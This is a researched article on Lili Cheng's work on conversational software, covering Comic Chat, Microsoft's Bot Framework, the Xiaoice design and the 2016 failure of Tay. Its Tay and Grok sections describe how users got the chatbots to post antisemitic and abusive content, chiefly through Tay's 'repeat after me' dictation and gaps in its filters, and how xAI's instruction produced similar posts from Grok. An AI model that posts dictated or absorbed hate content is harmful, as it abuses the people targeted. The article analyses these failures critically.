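# Lili Cheng on designing conversational AI and the lessons of Microsoft's Tay

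## Lili Cheng's work on computer conversation, from Comic Chat to the Bot Framework

Lili Cheng is a Microsoft executive, trained as an architect, who has worked since 1995 on software for conversation, at first between people and later between people and programs. A chatbot, or bot, is a program that people use by exchanging messages with it in ordinary language. Microsoft uses the wider term conversational AI for software that understands and answers typed or spoken language. In March 2016 the company withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot from the lab Cheng directed, within a day of launch because it was posting abuse. A week later, on stage at Microsoft's developer conference, Cheng demonstrated tools that other companies could use to build their own bots. Her views are of interest mainly because she answered for both a notorious failure and a toolkit that outside developers relied on.

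Before working in software, Lili Cheng worked on large commercial buildings and urban design for Nihon Sekkei in Tokyo and Skidmore, Owings and Merrill in Los Angeles, according to Microsoft's profile, *Lili Cheng*. She moved to Apple in 1993, according to Women of IXD's *Lili Cheng*, and worked on video conferencing and QuickTime VR in its Advanced Technology Group. She joined Microsoft's Virtual Worlds Group in 1995. In 2001 she started the Social Computing Group, where she led a project to organise Windows around people, projects and events. That project led to a move to the Windows division, and she oversaw design and user research for Windows Vista from 2004 to 2006, according to NYU Tisch's *Lili Cheng*.

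From 2009 to 2016 she ran FUSE Labs, short for Future Social Experiences. One of its projects, Bing Social, analysed the links people shared in Twitter and Facebook posts so that Bing could surface very new material. Tay came from the same lab. She told Fast Company in 2016 that her projects "all tended to be social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous". She then became a corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft's AI tools for developers, and later created and oversaw Copilot Studio, a product for building AI agents. She is now managing director of Microsoft Research Americas, which consists of the labs in Redmond, New England, New York City and Montreal.

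### How Comic Chat drew a conversation

Comic Chat, which Microsoft released in 1996, turned an online conversation into a comic strip as people typed. David Kurlander proposed the idea and wrote the first code in 1995, according to his own account, *Comic Chat*. He, Tim Skelly and David Salesin described the technique for the SIGGRAPH graphics conference. Cheng's group, the Virtual Worlds Group, helped him turn the prototype into a product. Microsoft credits Cheng with having worked on it there, but the evidence does not show what she did. Kurlander's list of 22 people who helped over the years does not include her, though he does not present it as complete.

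Other graphical chat programs of the time required users to steer a figure around a room and pick gestures from menus, and left them no pictorial record of the conversation. Kurlander's team wanted the software to do the drawing, so they collected transcripts from a chat service, marked whatever a computer could easily detect in them, and asked the comic artist Jim Woodring to illustrate one. They had worried that a good comic would require some grasp of what people meant, which was beyond the language software of 1995. Woodring's pages convinced them that a good comic could be made without it. They then set out to find the rules he followed and write them as code, which Kurlander called "reverse-engineering Jim".

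Comic Chat scans each typed line for cues to a character's gesture and expression. If somebody types "I can't make it :-(", the "I" at the start of the sentence makes the character point to itself, and the sad face makes it frown. Both can happen at once because most characters have separate drawings for heads and bodies. Capital letters mean shouting, LOL means laughter, a greeting produces a wave, and "are you" makes the character point at somebody else. When cues conflict, as in "Hi Sue, how are you?", which calls for both a wave and a pointing finger, the program follows a fixed order of priority. When there is no cue, it cycles through several neutral poses. Users can override the program's choice with an "emotion wheel", a disc with eight expressions around its rim, where distance from the centre sets the intensity.

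Next the program chooses which characters to show in the panel. Speakers always appear, and so do newcomers to the room, people who have just reacted with a gesture, and anyone a speaker has just begun to address. A panel holds at most five characters, since smaller faces are hard to read. The program looks for nicknames in the text to work out who is talking to whom, though users can also click on the person they mean.

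Arranging the characters is a small optimisation problem. For the set $C$ of characters in a panel, the program looks for the order and orientation with the lowest penalty:

$$\sum_{a,b \in C,\ a \neq b} \big(\text{Facing}(a,b) + \text{Neighbors}(a)\big)$$

If character $a$ has addressed $b$ while turned away from $b$, Facing adds 40 points. It adds 4 if $b$ is turned away from $a$, and 4 more for each character standing between them. Neighbors adds 1 point for each side on which $a$ has a new neighbour, which discourages needless shuffling between panels. The designers chose these numbers by judgement. In a panel of five, at most three characters can stand between a pair, adding 12 points, so a speaker facing the wrong way always counts as worse than the distance between the two. Five characters, each facing left or right, allow 3,840 arrangements. Instead of trying them all, the program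 places one character at a time in the best available spot and doesn't revisit earlier placements. This takes about thirty trials and usually gives an adequate panel, though not always the best one.

Comic Chat places the word balloons last. Readers read them from top to bottom and left to right, so the layout has to preserve the order in which people spoke. The program also reserves a channel beneath each balloon for its tail and shifts later balloons aside if they would block it. It starts a new panel when a balloon will not fit, when a sixth character would have to enter, or when someone who has already spoken in the panel speaks again. Each user's computer composes its own panels, so two people in the same conversation may see different comics.

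Comic Chat shipped in 24 languages with Internet Explorer 3 and later versions of Windows, and had millions of users. MSN, Microsoft's online service, turned off its comic chat servers in 2001 because, according to Kurlander, it wanted more advertising space on the page.

Comic Chat's users began to play the characters they had picked, which its makers had not foreseen. Kurlander reported in a 1998 paper, *Comic Chat: From Research To Product*, that people who chose the space alien talked about flying saucers, and those who chose the cat often pretended to be one. This was an observation from watching users, not a controlled experiment, but the drawings were evidently changing what people typed. Rooms with twenty or more people became hard to follow in the comic format, and veterans of text chat tended to stay with text.

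### From drawn characters to chatbots

A person normally controlled each character in Comic Chat, but bots already existed on Internet Relay Chat, the text-chat network that Comic Chat used. In one early demonstration, a Cub Scout held a comic-strip conversation with a version of Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. A bot's designers, rather than its users, decide who the character is. They give it a persona, which is a consistent character, tone and backstory. A social chatbot is built for company and entertainment rather than for a single practical task.

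Cheng does not think every bot needs much of a persona. In a 2018 interview with Risman, *Microsoft’s Lili Cheng on making bots more human*, she called a bot "just a conversational app". Her example of one with very little character was a translator bot inside Skype, where a personality would only get in the way of the two people talking. She put Xiaoice, Microsoft's social chatbot in China, at the other end of the range. A bot for the insurer Progressive fell in between, speaking as Flo, a character the company already used.

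She also said that software should do more with what people say and type, so that they have less to operate, a principle that had lasted since Comic Chat. In her account, the idea is as old as the command line, which was already a dialogue between a person and a machine. Comic Chat applied it to gestures, and twenty years later Microsoft proposed applying it to nearly everything.

### Conversation as a platform

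Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented that proposal as "Conversation as a Platform" on 30 March 2016 at Build, the company's developer conference. In the published transcript, Nadella and Myerson's *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), he describes human language as the new layer through which people would operate computers. Bots would replace applications, and digital assistants such as Microsoft's Cortana would replace browsers and call on bots for their users.

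Lilian Rincon, from the Skype team, demonstrated the plan in Skype by asking Cortana to block out the dates of a trip to Dublin. Cortana brought a hotel chain's bot into the conversation and passed on the city and dates, and Rincon booked a room without opening another app or repeating herself. For this to work, she had to give Cortana access to her messages and calendar.

Nadella expected an effect as profound as that of the graphical interface, the web or the touch screen. His slight evidence was a story about a colleague's 80-year-old mother in China, who had found websites and apps too hard but was at ease with the messaging service WeChat, where she also dealt with businesses and bots. The story shows that messaging can be easier to learn than an app, but not that people would rather type a request than press a button for tasks they already know how to do. Nadella also acknowledged that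 Tay, withdrawn the week before, had not been "up to this mark".

### One message through the Bot Framework

The practical part of the plan was the Bot Framework, a toolkit for building a bot once and connecting it to many messaging services. Cheng's team was responsible for it (O'Reilly, *Lili Cheng on bot personalities*, 2016). At Build, she and her colleague Dan Driscoll demonstrated it with bots that sold pizza. A request for a large pepperoni pizza travels as follows.

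1. The customer types the request in Skype, Slack, a text message or some other service. Microsoft calls each of these a channel.
2. A relay called the Bot Connector carries the message to the bot, which is usually a web application on a server. Messages from all channels arrive in one standard format, as explained in Microsoft's *What is the Bot Framework SDK?*, so the developer need not write a separate version for each.
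3. Language-understanding software turns the sentence into data. Cheng showed a rule that matched requests to deliver some quantity of some size of pizza with some topping. The rule accepted "order" and "buy" as well as "deliver", and the tool suggested further synonyms. Here it yields a size (large) and a topping (pepperoni).
4. The developer's code checks those details against what an order must contain. The crust is missing, so the code prepares a question about it. Once the order is complete, the code asks the customer to confirm and sends it to the pizza company's system.
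5. The question about the crust goes back through the connector and appears in the channel where the customer wrote. The answer starts the same loop again.

Driscoll's tools were available that day, while Cheng previewed experimental ones and showed what happens when step 3 fails. One customer wanted pizzas delivered to "my crib". The software did not recognize the slang, so Cheng tagged the word as a location, and from then on the bot could use it. The bot could not handle another request, for delivery to "Moscone at 2:00", and passed the conversation to a human worker. The worker's screen showed suggested replies and a half-completed order form, on which the software had labelled Moscone, a conference centre, as a person. The worker corrected the label, and the correction became training material.

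The bot learned from users in the sense that what customers typed changed how it handled later messages, but an employee decided what it should learn. Cheng said she would add the slang only "if I think it's appropriate".

Popular Science's *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army Of Bots* similarly reported at the time that developers had to code each interaction by hand, which could help prevent another Tay. That was a fair description of the first release. A pizza bot is unlikely to insult anyone if a developer wrote all its sentences, but it can discuss only what the developer foresaw.

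### What became of the framework

Microsoft kept extending the Bot Framework for some years but has since retired it. The company has archived the software development kit (SDK), the code library that developers build with, and no longer updates it. It stopped handling support tickets on 31 December 2025. Existing bots need not stop working as a result. In a release note reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/botbuilder-python 4.17.1*, Microsoft says that existing customers will see no disruption but will get no more support or product updates. Microsoft has already shut down two of the older language services, LUIS and QnA Maker, so bots that depend on them are worse off.

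Microsoft's *Azure Bot Framework SDK to Agents SDK migration guidance* explains the change. Developers used the framework to set out topics and dialogues in advance, but the industry norm is now generative AI, which composes its own answers based on a company's information. The framework's successor for programmers is the Microsoft 365 Agents SDK. People who would rather build an agent on a hosted service with little code can use Copilot Studio, the product Cheng oversaw. Copilot Studio is a separate product from the framework, but Microsoft's profile of Cheng traces her work on it to the conversation projects that began in 2015, including the Bot Framework.

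Developers who move a bot to the new kit can keep their existing Azure resources (their accounts and services in Microsoft's cloud) and still connect one agent to many channels. The first and last steps of the pizza order's journey are therefore much the same. The middle steps have changed most, because language models now do much of what once required hand-written rules and scripted replies.

### Two forecasts from December 2015

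In 2015, Microsoft asked 16 of its research leaders for predictions and published them as *From AI and data science to cryptography*. Cheng predicted that in 2016 "conversation assistants" would increasingly mediate people's online conversations, making them funnier and more productive. Assistants caught on later than she predicted. In 2016 the Skype assistant was still a preview, and in 2018 she told Risman that people were not necessarily used to dealing with businesses by chat. Conversing with an assistant has since become ordinary, but Cheng expected assistants to take part in conversations between people, and most use today is one person making a request to one assistant.

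She predicted that in 2026 every child who goes to school would learn to code, giving people more control over how computers affect their lives. That has not literally happened, since programming is still optional or absent in many schools. Three months after the forecast, however, she told developers at Build that improving a bot did not really require knowing how to code, and Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, one of her products, on much the same promise.

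## How Tay failed and how Cheng explained it

The pizza bot that Cheng demonstrated at Build learned new words only when an employee approved them. Tay, which her lab and the Bing team had put on Twitter a week earlier, seems to have had no such check. Microsoft launched it on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in casual conversation, aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. Its persona was a sometimes rude young American woman who wrote in slang and emoji and had, in the words of its slogan, "zero chill". Users could ask it for a horoscope, play a game with it or send it a selfie for comment. It described a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room", according to Fast Company's design site, Fastco.Design.

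### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet went out at 8:14 am. The most detailed timeline comes from *Tay AI*, an entry on Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about the bot on /pol/, a politics board on the anonymous forum 4chan where deliberately offensive posts are common. The thread drew 315 responses, as readers tried the bot at once and shared screenshots of the worst replies they could get. Shortly after midnight, the account signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted many of its tweets, and some users protested the deletions with the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

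New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, which was far too many for a small team to read before they appeared.

The offensive tweets included Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler, racist and misogynistic abuse, sexual remarks, and conspiracy theories about the 11 September attacks and the moon landings. Some insulted real people, including Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom online harassers had already targeted. The tweets did not express a consistent point of view. Within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism, as The Verge reported in an article reproduced by Zeus News (2016).

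Microsoft's staff accidentally switched the account back on during testing on 30 March, the day of Nadella's speech at Build, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020). Tay repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, by Know Your Meme's count. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. Three days later, NDTV's *Why A Chatbot Creeped Out Microsoft's AI-Focused CEO* (2016) reported that the company still planned to reintroduce Tay, but Microsoft never did. It released a successor, Zo, with stricter limits on what the bot would discuss.

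### How abuse got into the replies

Microsoft never published Tay's design, and it declined to discuss the algorithm with reporters, according to NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Outsiders have had to rely on the company's launch publicity, a few remarks by its staff, and Tay's tweets.

Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data, as Fortune (2016) reported on launch day. On its website, the company described this data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" but did not say where it came from. Improvisational comedians wrote additional material.

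According to Neff and Nagy (2016) in *Talking to Bots*, Tay's program for generating replies came from Microsoft's Xiaoice. They write that both bots stored recorded conversations, searched them for situations like the current one, and ranked the possible answers. This works for small talk because people often ask each other the same things. Xiaoice's makers claimed that its stored situations covered 51 per cent of common conversations. But finding a likely answer doesn't ensure that it is true or decent. When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that "it was made up", a claim some people online make when the subject comes up.

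Tay had a topic filter, a rule or classifier that stops a chatbot from discussing listed subjects or using listed words. New America mentions prepared answers on some sensitive political subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. The filter evidently did not cover Hitler or genocide, which NPR gave as examples of words that bot makers usually block.

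The easiest way to get an abusive tweet out of Tay was to write "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, which Tay would then post. This required no machine learning. The Verge's reporter searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest had been copied from users this way. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the function as built in, though Microsoft has not explained why it was there.

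Some later accounts blame the affair mostly on this function. It probably explains many of the worst screenshots, but nobody has published a count, and some offensive replies were not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". According to IEEE Spectrum, the bot had absorbed language from trolls. That is plausible, because Microsoft advertised that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, and the company recorded conversations to tailor replies to each person. But the Gervais answer could also have come from the original public data, and outsiders cannot tell which without Microsoft's records.

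Rivas and colleagues are more definite, writing that every conversation went into a database and that the model trained itself on each one as it arrived. They cite Neff and Nagy, who describe only how conversations were stored and searched, and who say they did not set out to explain Tay's inner workings. The best evidence of same-day learning is Know Your Meme's report that Tay began raising /pol/'s favourite themes with people who had not mentioned them. That report is an impression from screenshots, and it is consistent with fast learning but doesn't prove it. The dictation and the gaps in the filter are well established, but the role of learning is still a matter of inference.

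### Why the tests missed it

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. The stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Lee did not say whether anyone had asked the testers to attack it. People in an ordinary user study have little reason to keep trying to make a chatbot praise Hitler, but Twitter users who succeeded got a screenshot that others would share.

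Xiaoice's record was just as poor a guide. The bot had about 40 million users in China and no comparable scandal, and Lee cited its success as a reason for trying something similar in a very different culture. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, pointed out that Xiaoice had learned from a heavily censored internet, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to corrupt it. Neff and Nagy add that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. Microsoft therefore had good evidence that people would enjoy talking to such a bot, but almost none about what a hostile crowd could do with it in public.

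Rivas and colleagues suggest that Tay might have succeeded on a better-moderated site such as GitHub or Stack Overflow. This is doubtful, because programmers go to those sites for help with code, and a bot that posts whatever anyone dictates would be vulnerable there too.

### What Microsoft and Cheng said

In one of its first statements, on 24 March, Microsoft said that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate and reflected the way people were talking to it. In another that day, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

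Lee apologised on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that the company was "deeply sorry". He attributed the tweets to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack". As Vanian noted, he did not say what the oversight was. Lee wrote that the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

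Readers disagreed about whether this was an admission or an excuse. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson holds that bots should never bear moral responsibility and that powerful companies have to set an example by accepting it themselves. In *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she therefore praised Microsoft for writing "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." Neff and Nagy read the same post as blaming users. Both readings have some basis, because Lee took responsibility for failing to foresee the problem, which is a narrower admission than saying that the product was badly designed.

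On 6 April, Cheng told Ina Fried of Recode that the lesson of Tay was not that bots are bad. Instead, in a remark quoted by Women of IXD, she said that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use them". She added that much of the job was understanding how people converse and which social norms they follow. This advice to designers is hard to disagree with, but it does not identify which human behaviour her team had failed to think about or which feature should have been different.

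She was more specific that autumn, when VentureBeat asked her whether Tay would return (*How Microsoft plans to find you the best bots*). She said Microsoft was running other experiments but wanted to test them more privately first. She explained that such bots are not very good at the start, and that good social software grows over time and develops unnaturally if pushed too hard. Big companies, she said, find it harder to let things grow like this. She said she had "learned a ton" and that the episode had left her inspired by Microsoft. She discussed Tay again on O'Reilly's bots podcast in September 2016 and in the Financial Times' *Engineering your own chatbot* (2017).

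Microsoft was harsher about users than Cheng was in her quoted remarks to Recode and VentureBeat, where she did not blame them for Tay's failure. In a summary of an October 2016 event where Cheng spoke, the company described Tay as a bot "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls".

Cheng's personal share of the responsibility is hard to determine. Fastco.Design reports that Tay was developed in FUSE Labs and calls it one of her chatbots. As the lab's director, she was answerable for its work. But the published accounts do not identify who designed the repeat function, chose the filtered topics or approved the launch, and it was Lee who apologised, on behalf of the company.

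Cheng's remedy of private testing and slow growth only partly addresses what went wrong. Microsoft had already tested Tay on selected users, and more private testing would have helped only if some testers had tried to break it. Slow growth is the better suggestion, because a bot that sends a hundred tweets an hour gives people time to notice and fix a problem.

### Could Microsoft have prevented it?

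Quinn's objection was that Microsoft had not considered misuse at all. After Tay insulted her, she blamed "content-neutral algorithms", meaning ones that treat abuse like any other text. She also tweeted that designers in 2016 had failed if they were not asking how someone could use their product to hurt people. (Cheng's 2018 guidelines for bots include one on misuse.)

There had been warnings. Twitter's chief executive had admitted in 2015 that the company was bad at dealing with abuse. Ingram (2016) recalled in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Coca-Cola launched a bot that same year to retweet messages from fans, and Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Tay's "repeat after me" problem was nearly the same.

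Ingram also reported three remedies from Azeem Azhar, a specialist in artificial intelligence. Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check the tweets for the first few days, even if that slowed the bot down. Blocking terms would have taken little effort and caught the praise of Hitler and the common slurs, but it would have missed abuse that uses ordinary words, such as a claim that the moon landings were a hoax or that a named woman is not a real woman. Manual checking would have caught nearly everything, but keeping up with Tay's actual speed would have required ten reviewers, each checking ten tweets a minute without a break. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) proposed the simpler fix of stopping Tay from repeating what users wrote.

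Experienced makers of Twitter bots were less forgiving. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) collects some of their comments from an article by Sarah Jeong in Motherboard. Darius Kazemi said that the team should have run the bot a million times in a day, read as much of the output as possible, and designed out whatever they disliked. He makes his own bots seem as inhuman as he can, because an insult from an obvious machine hurts less. Microsoft had instead given Tay the most human persona it could. Another bot maker, thricedotted, was astonished that anyone would let an algorithm take in data that nobody had vetted. Microsoft claimed to have cleaned the training data, so this criticism applies better to what users typed after the launch.

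Kazemi's test would probably have exposed bad material in the stored replies. It would have revealed the repeat function only if somebody had thought to type the command, which requires imagining what a hostile user would do, as Quinn was asking.

Whether there was a coordinated attack is also disputed. Walker (2016) doubted it the day after the launch in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, an article for Reason. He argued that people need no plan to post outrageous things at a chatbot, and that outsiders often mistake a subculture's spontaneous behaviour for a conspiracy. The 4chan thread is some evidence against his view. Posters there told people where to find Tay, and IEEE Spectrum reports that they urged others to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. But strangers egging each other on is a loose kind of coordination, and no one has shown how much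 of the abuse came from the thread's readers. Tay also gave a crude sexual reply to a comment about pop singers from an MIT Technology Review reporter who was not trying to provoke it.

The dispute over coordination matters less for judging Tay's design than either side supposed. Coordination increased the amount of abuse, but a single user could dictate a tweet without any help. Microsoft's phrase "this specific attack" makes the abuse sound elaborate, but a user only had to type "repeat after me" and the sentence they wanted Tay to post.

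### Whom Twitter users blamed

Commentators noticed early that the trolls were getting more of the blame than the engineers. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) said that much of the coverage made it sound as if Microsoft had released an innocent chatbot and Twitter had ruined it.

Neff and Nagy studied how ordinary users talked about the affair. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different person, posted from 23 March to 6 April 2016. Each tweet carried one of three Tay hashtags and commented on the bot's behaviour or personality. They used a phenomenological method to try to describe how people experienced Tay, without testing a hypothesis. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, noted their own impressions, and met to compare their readings and look for blind spots.

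Neff and Nagy found two broad themes in how users saw Tay. In one, Tay was a victim, either a naive creature or a mirror that had shown people their own ugliness. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise at all. In the other, Tay was a threat, and users compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The victim theme places the fault in human nature and the threat theme places it in runaway technology. Neff and Nagy found neither satisfying. They argue that Tay's behaviour resulted from the interaction between the program and its users, an idea they call symbiotic agency.

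The study shows what kinds of blame people assigned, but it gives no figures for how common each was, and people who tweet under a hashtag are not a cross-section of the public. Both themes tend to leave out the company's particular choices, because describing Tay as a mirror or an apocalypse draws attention away from its designers. Microsoft's line about trolls corrupting Tay's learning is a version of the victim story. Symbiotic agency better describes how the tweets came about, but it does not settle who should have prevented them. Only Microsoft could have removed the repeat function or widened the filter.

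### Grok in July 2025

Nine years after Tay, Grok, a far more capable chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced similar posts on the same platform, by then called X. Grok is built on a large language model, which composes new text instead of choosing among stored replies. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported xAI's apology. The company said outdated code in an update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay.

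Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, attributed Grok's posts partly to xAI's own written instructions. Over the preceding holiday weekend, the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thought Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed as well. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025).

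The two failures had different causes. Tay's users could dictate its tweets and perhaps alter its later replies. According to xAI, a change made by its own engineers led Grok to pick up the tone of posts already on X. Tay had no known equivalent of Grok's instruction to be politically incorrect. Both companies, however, made the mistake of letting text from a platform full of abuse shape a bot's public replies without an effective check before they were posted.

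## Xiaoice, Rinna and Zo: social chatbots in China, Japan and the United States

Microsoft tried Tay on Americans because a similar bot was already popular in China. That bot, Xiaoice ("Little Ice", also written XiaoBing), launched in May 2014 and spread to WeChat, Weibo and dozens of other services. By August 2015 it had a Japanese counterpart, Rinna, on the messaging service LINE. An American one, Zo, followed in December 2016.

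A team in China under Di Li built Xiaoice, according to Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot*. Cheng spoke about Xiaoice in public, and some accounts credit her with it. Bruner, in *O'Reilly Bots*, billed her as "the exec behind Xiaoice and Tay". *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), by Zhou, Li and colleagues, credits the development to Microsoft's Search Technology Center Asia and Microsoft Research Asia, and does not list Cheng as an author. Rinna and Zo used the same underlying framework as Xiaoice. Microsoft has mentioned a "Zo team" without naming its members, and the evidence does not show that Cheng ran either bot.

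### How Xiaoice chose a reply

To create Xiaoice's persona for China, the designers collected the conversations of millions of people and picked out the users who did not swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of these were young women, so the designers made Xiaoice an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. This inference is weak, because people who are polite online are not necessarily the ones others would like to confide in.

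To read a user's mood, the software first rewrote each message so that it made sense on its own. In one of the paper's examples, the bot offers to send a song called "The Time Machine" and the user answers "Okay", which becomes "Okay, send The Time Machine". Classifiers then labelled the topic, the user's intention (such as a greeting or a request), the user's opinion of the topic, and one of five types of emotion. They also tracked how the emotion had changed during the conversation. If the software had details about the user, such as age, interests and occupation, it added them. The resulting description in this example is of a quiet 25-year-old salesman whose mood has gone from nervous to neutral. From that description, a set of rules specified that Xiaoice's reply should be happy, positive, on the same topic and in character.

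Candidate replies came from three places.

- **Stored exchanges.** The software searched a database of earlier messages and replies for up to 400 candidates. Some came from public websites, but by 2018 Xiaoice's own past conversations supplied 70 per cent of its replies.
- **Newly generated text.** A neural network trained on those exchanges wrote up to 20 candidates, word by word. It took both descriptions into account at every word, which helped it to stay in character. A similar network without a persona gave its age as 16 and then as 18, while Xiaoice stuck to 18.
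- **Stored sentences.** The software also searched quotations from lectures and news reports. For a question about Beijing it added related topics, such as the Great Wall, to avoid finding sentences that merely repeated the question.

A ranking program scored each candidate reply on how well it fitted the message, the conversation so far and the persona, and Xiaoice picked at random from those above a threshold. If none qualified, or the user's message contained improper content, Xiaoice used a line written by staff, such as "let us talk about something else".

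Zhou and colleagues tested replies from stored exchanges and generated replies, separately and together. Three judges rated the replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to keep it going). Stored replies averaged 0.87 and generated ones 0.40, but the two combined averaged 1.09. Generated replies were usually worse, but they were available when the database had nothing suitable.

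Xiaoice learned from its users and had stored more than 30 billion exchanges by May 2018. Before storing an exchange, the software checked it for inappropriate content and for replies that did not fit the persona. Tay's reply program came from Xiaoice, according to Neff and Nagy, but Tay evidently lacked an adequate version of this check. The Xiaoice paper describes the software two years after Tay, so it does not show how much of the filtering existed when Microsoft adapted the program.

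### Conversation turns per session

The designers tuned Xiaoice for a measure they call conversation-turns per session, or CPS. A turn, in their numbered examples, is one message from the user together with the bot's reply. CPS is the average number of turns in a session. If there are $N$ sessions and session $i$ has $t_i$ turns, then

$$\text{CPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

Suppose three sessions last 4, 10 and 55 turns. Their average number of conversation-turns per session (CPS) is 69 ÷ 3 = 23, the same figure Zhou and colleagues report for Xiaoice in July 2018. If a fourth user asks about the weather, gets the answer and leaves after one turn, CPS falls to 17.5, even though the bot did what the user wanted.

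Xiaoice's first version scored 5. The designers put digital assistants at 1 to 3, and found in their own user study that conversations between people scored 9. They knew that useful skills could lower the score, and that a bot could raise it just by answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They therefore averaged the score over one to six months and also counted active users, reasoning that bored people would not come back. The count of active users was needed because people who give up on a bot have no further sessions to include in the average.

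A few very long sessions can also dominate the average. The longest typed conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. Averaged with 396 sessions of five turns each, it would give a CPS of 23. Zhou and colleagues do not report a median, so readers can learn little about a typical session from their figure.

### What Cheng drew from Xiaoice

O'Reilly's *Humanizing AI development* records the title of a keynote on China and Xiaoice that Cheng gave at an artificial intelligence conference in New York in 2016. A news report by Katyanna Quach, excerpted in Eponymous Pickle's *Cultural Differences in Chatbots* (2016), describes Cheng telling an audience about Microsoft's decision to follow its success in China with a bot on American Twitter. The audience laughed when she asked, "What could go wrong?", but the joke doesn't explain why the results differed between the two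 countries.

"People aren't binary," Cheng said at a conference held by the chip maker Micron in October 2018, as quoted in Micron's *Conversational AI* (2019). "They're messy." They change the subject, interrupt, argue or just listen, and a bot that expects an orderly exchange will respond badly. She wanted designers to think about social and emotional skills as well as tasks because, as Micron reported, "the moment you have a voice, people attach feelings to it". Cheng offered this as a reason to build more empathetic bots. It is an equally good reason for caution, since people may attach feelings to a bot whether or not its makers deserve their trust.

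Between the two talks, Xiaoice's reported audience grew from 40 million to more than 650 million. Much of that growth may come from different ways of counting. The figures below are from Fortune (2016), BusinessLive's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017), Microsoft, Micron and the designers.

| Date | Reported audience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 40 million followers on Weibo, of whom 15 million chatted with the bot | Fortune |
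| August 2016 | 150 million active users | Zhou and colleagues |
| October 2016 | More than 40 million users in China and Japan | Eponymous Pickle |
| August 2017 | 100 million users in China | BusinessLive |
| August 2017 | 500 million active users | Zhou and colleagues |
| July 2018 | 660 million active users | Zhou and colleagues |
| 2018 | 660 million "online users", but also 100 million "friends" | Microsoft |
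| January 2019 | More than 650 million users | Micron |

Zhou and colleagues define active users as subscribed users, which probably accounts for their much higher totals. Someone who added Xiaoice as a contact and never wrote to it again could count as active. The 660 million also includes users of the sister bots in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia.

### Did culture make the difference?

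It is tempting to conclude that Chinese users were simply kinder to Xiaoice than Americans were to Tay.

Soon after Tay's withdrawal, Charlie Custer, an editor at Tech in Asia, ran a rough experiment on WeChat, sending Xiaoice some of the things that people had said to Tay. *Microsoft’s WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn’t racist like Tay* (McEleny, 2016) reported that Xiaoice resisted better than Tay and almost concluded that Custer was a bad person. Custer was deliberately copying hostile users, so kinder users cannot explain the result. Xiaoice's filters or its stored conversations might explain it, but one person's test cannot separate the two.

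Xiaoice had also had time to improve. WeChat banned it in 2014 over privacy and foul language, then let it return after Microsoft worked with WeChat to make it safer. Microsoft had been running Xiaoice for 22 months by the time Tay launched, whereas Twitter was Tay's first exposure to the general public.

Xiaoice's chats were also less public than Tay's tweets, so a troll had less to gain, though according to Zhou and colleagues, users had publicly posted more than 6 million of their conversations with it by August 2015.

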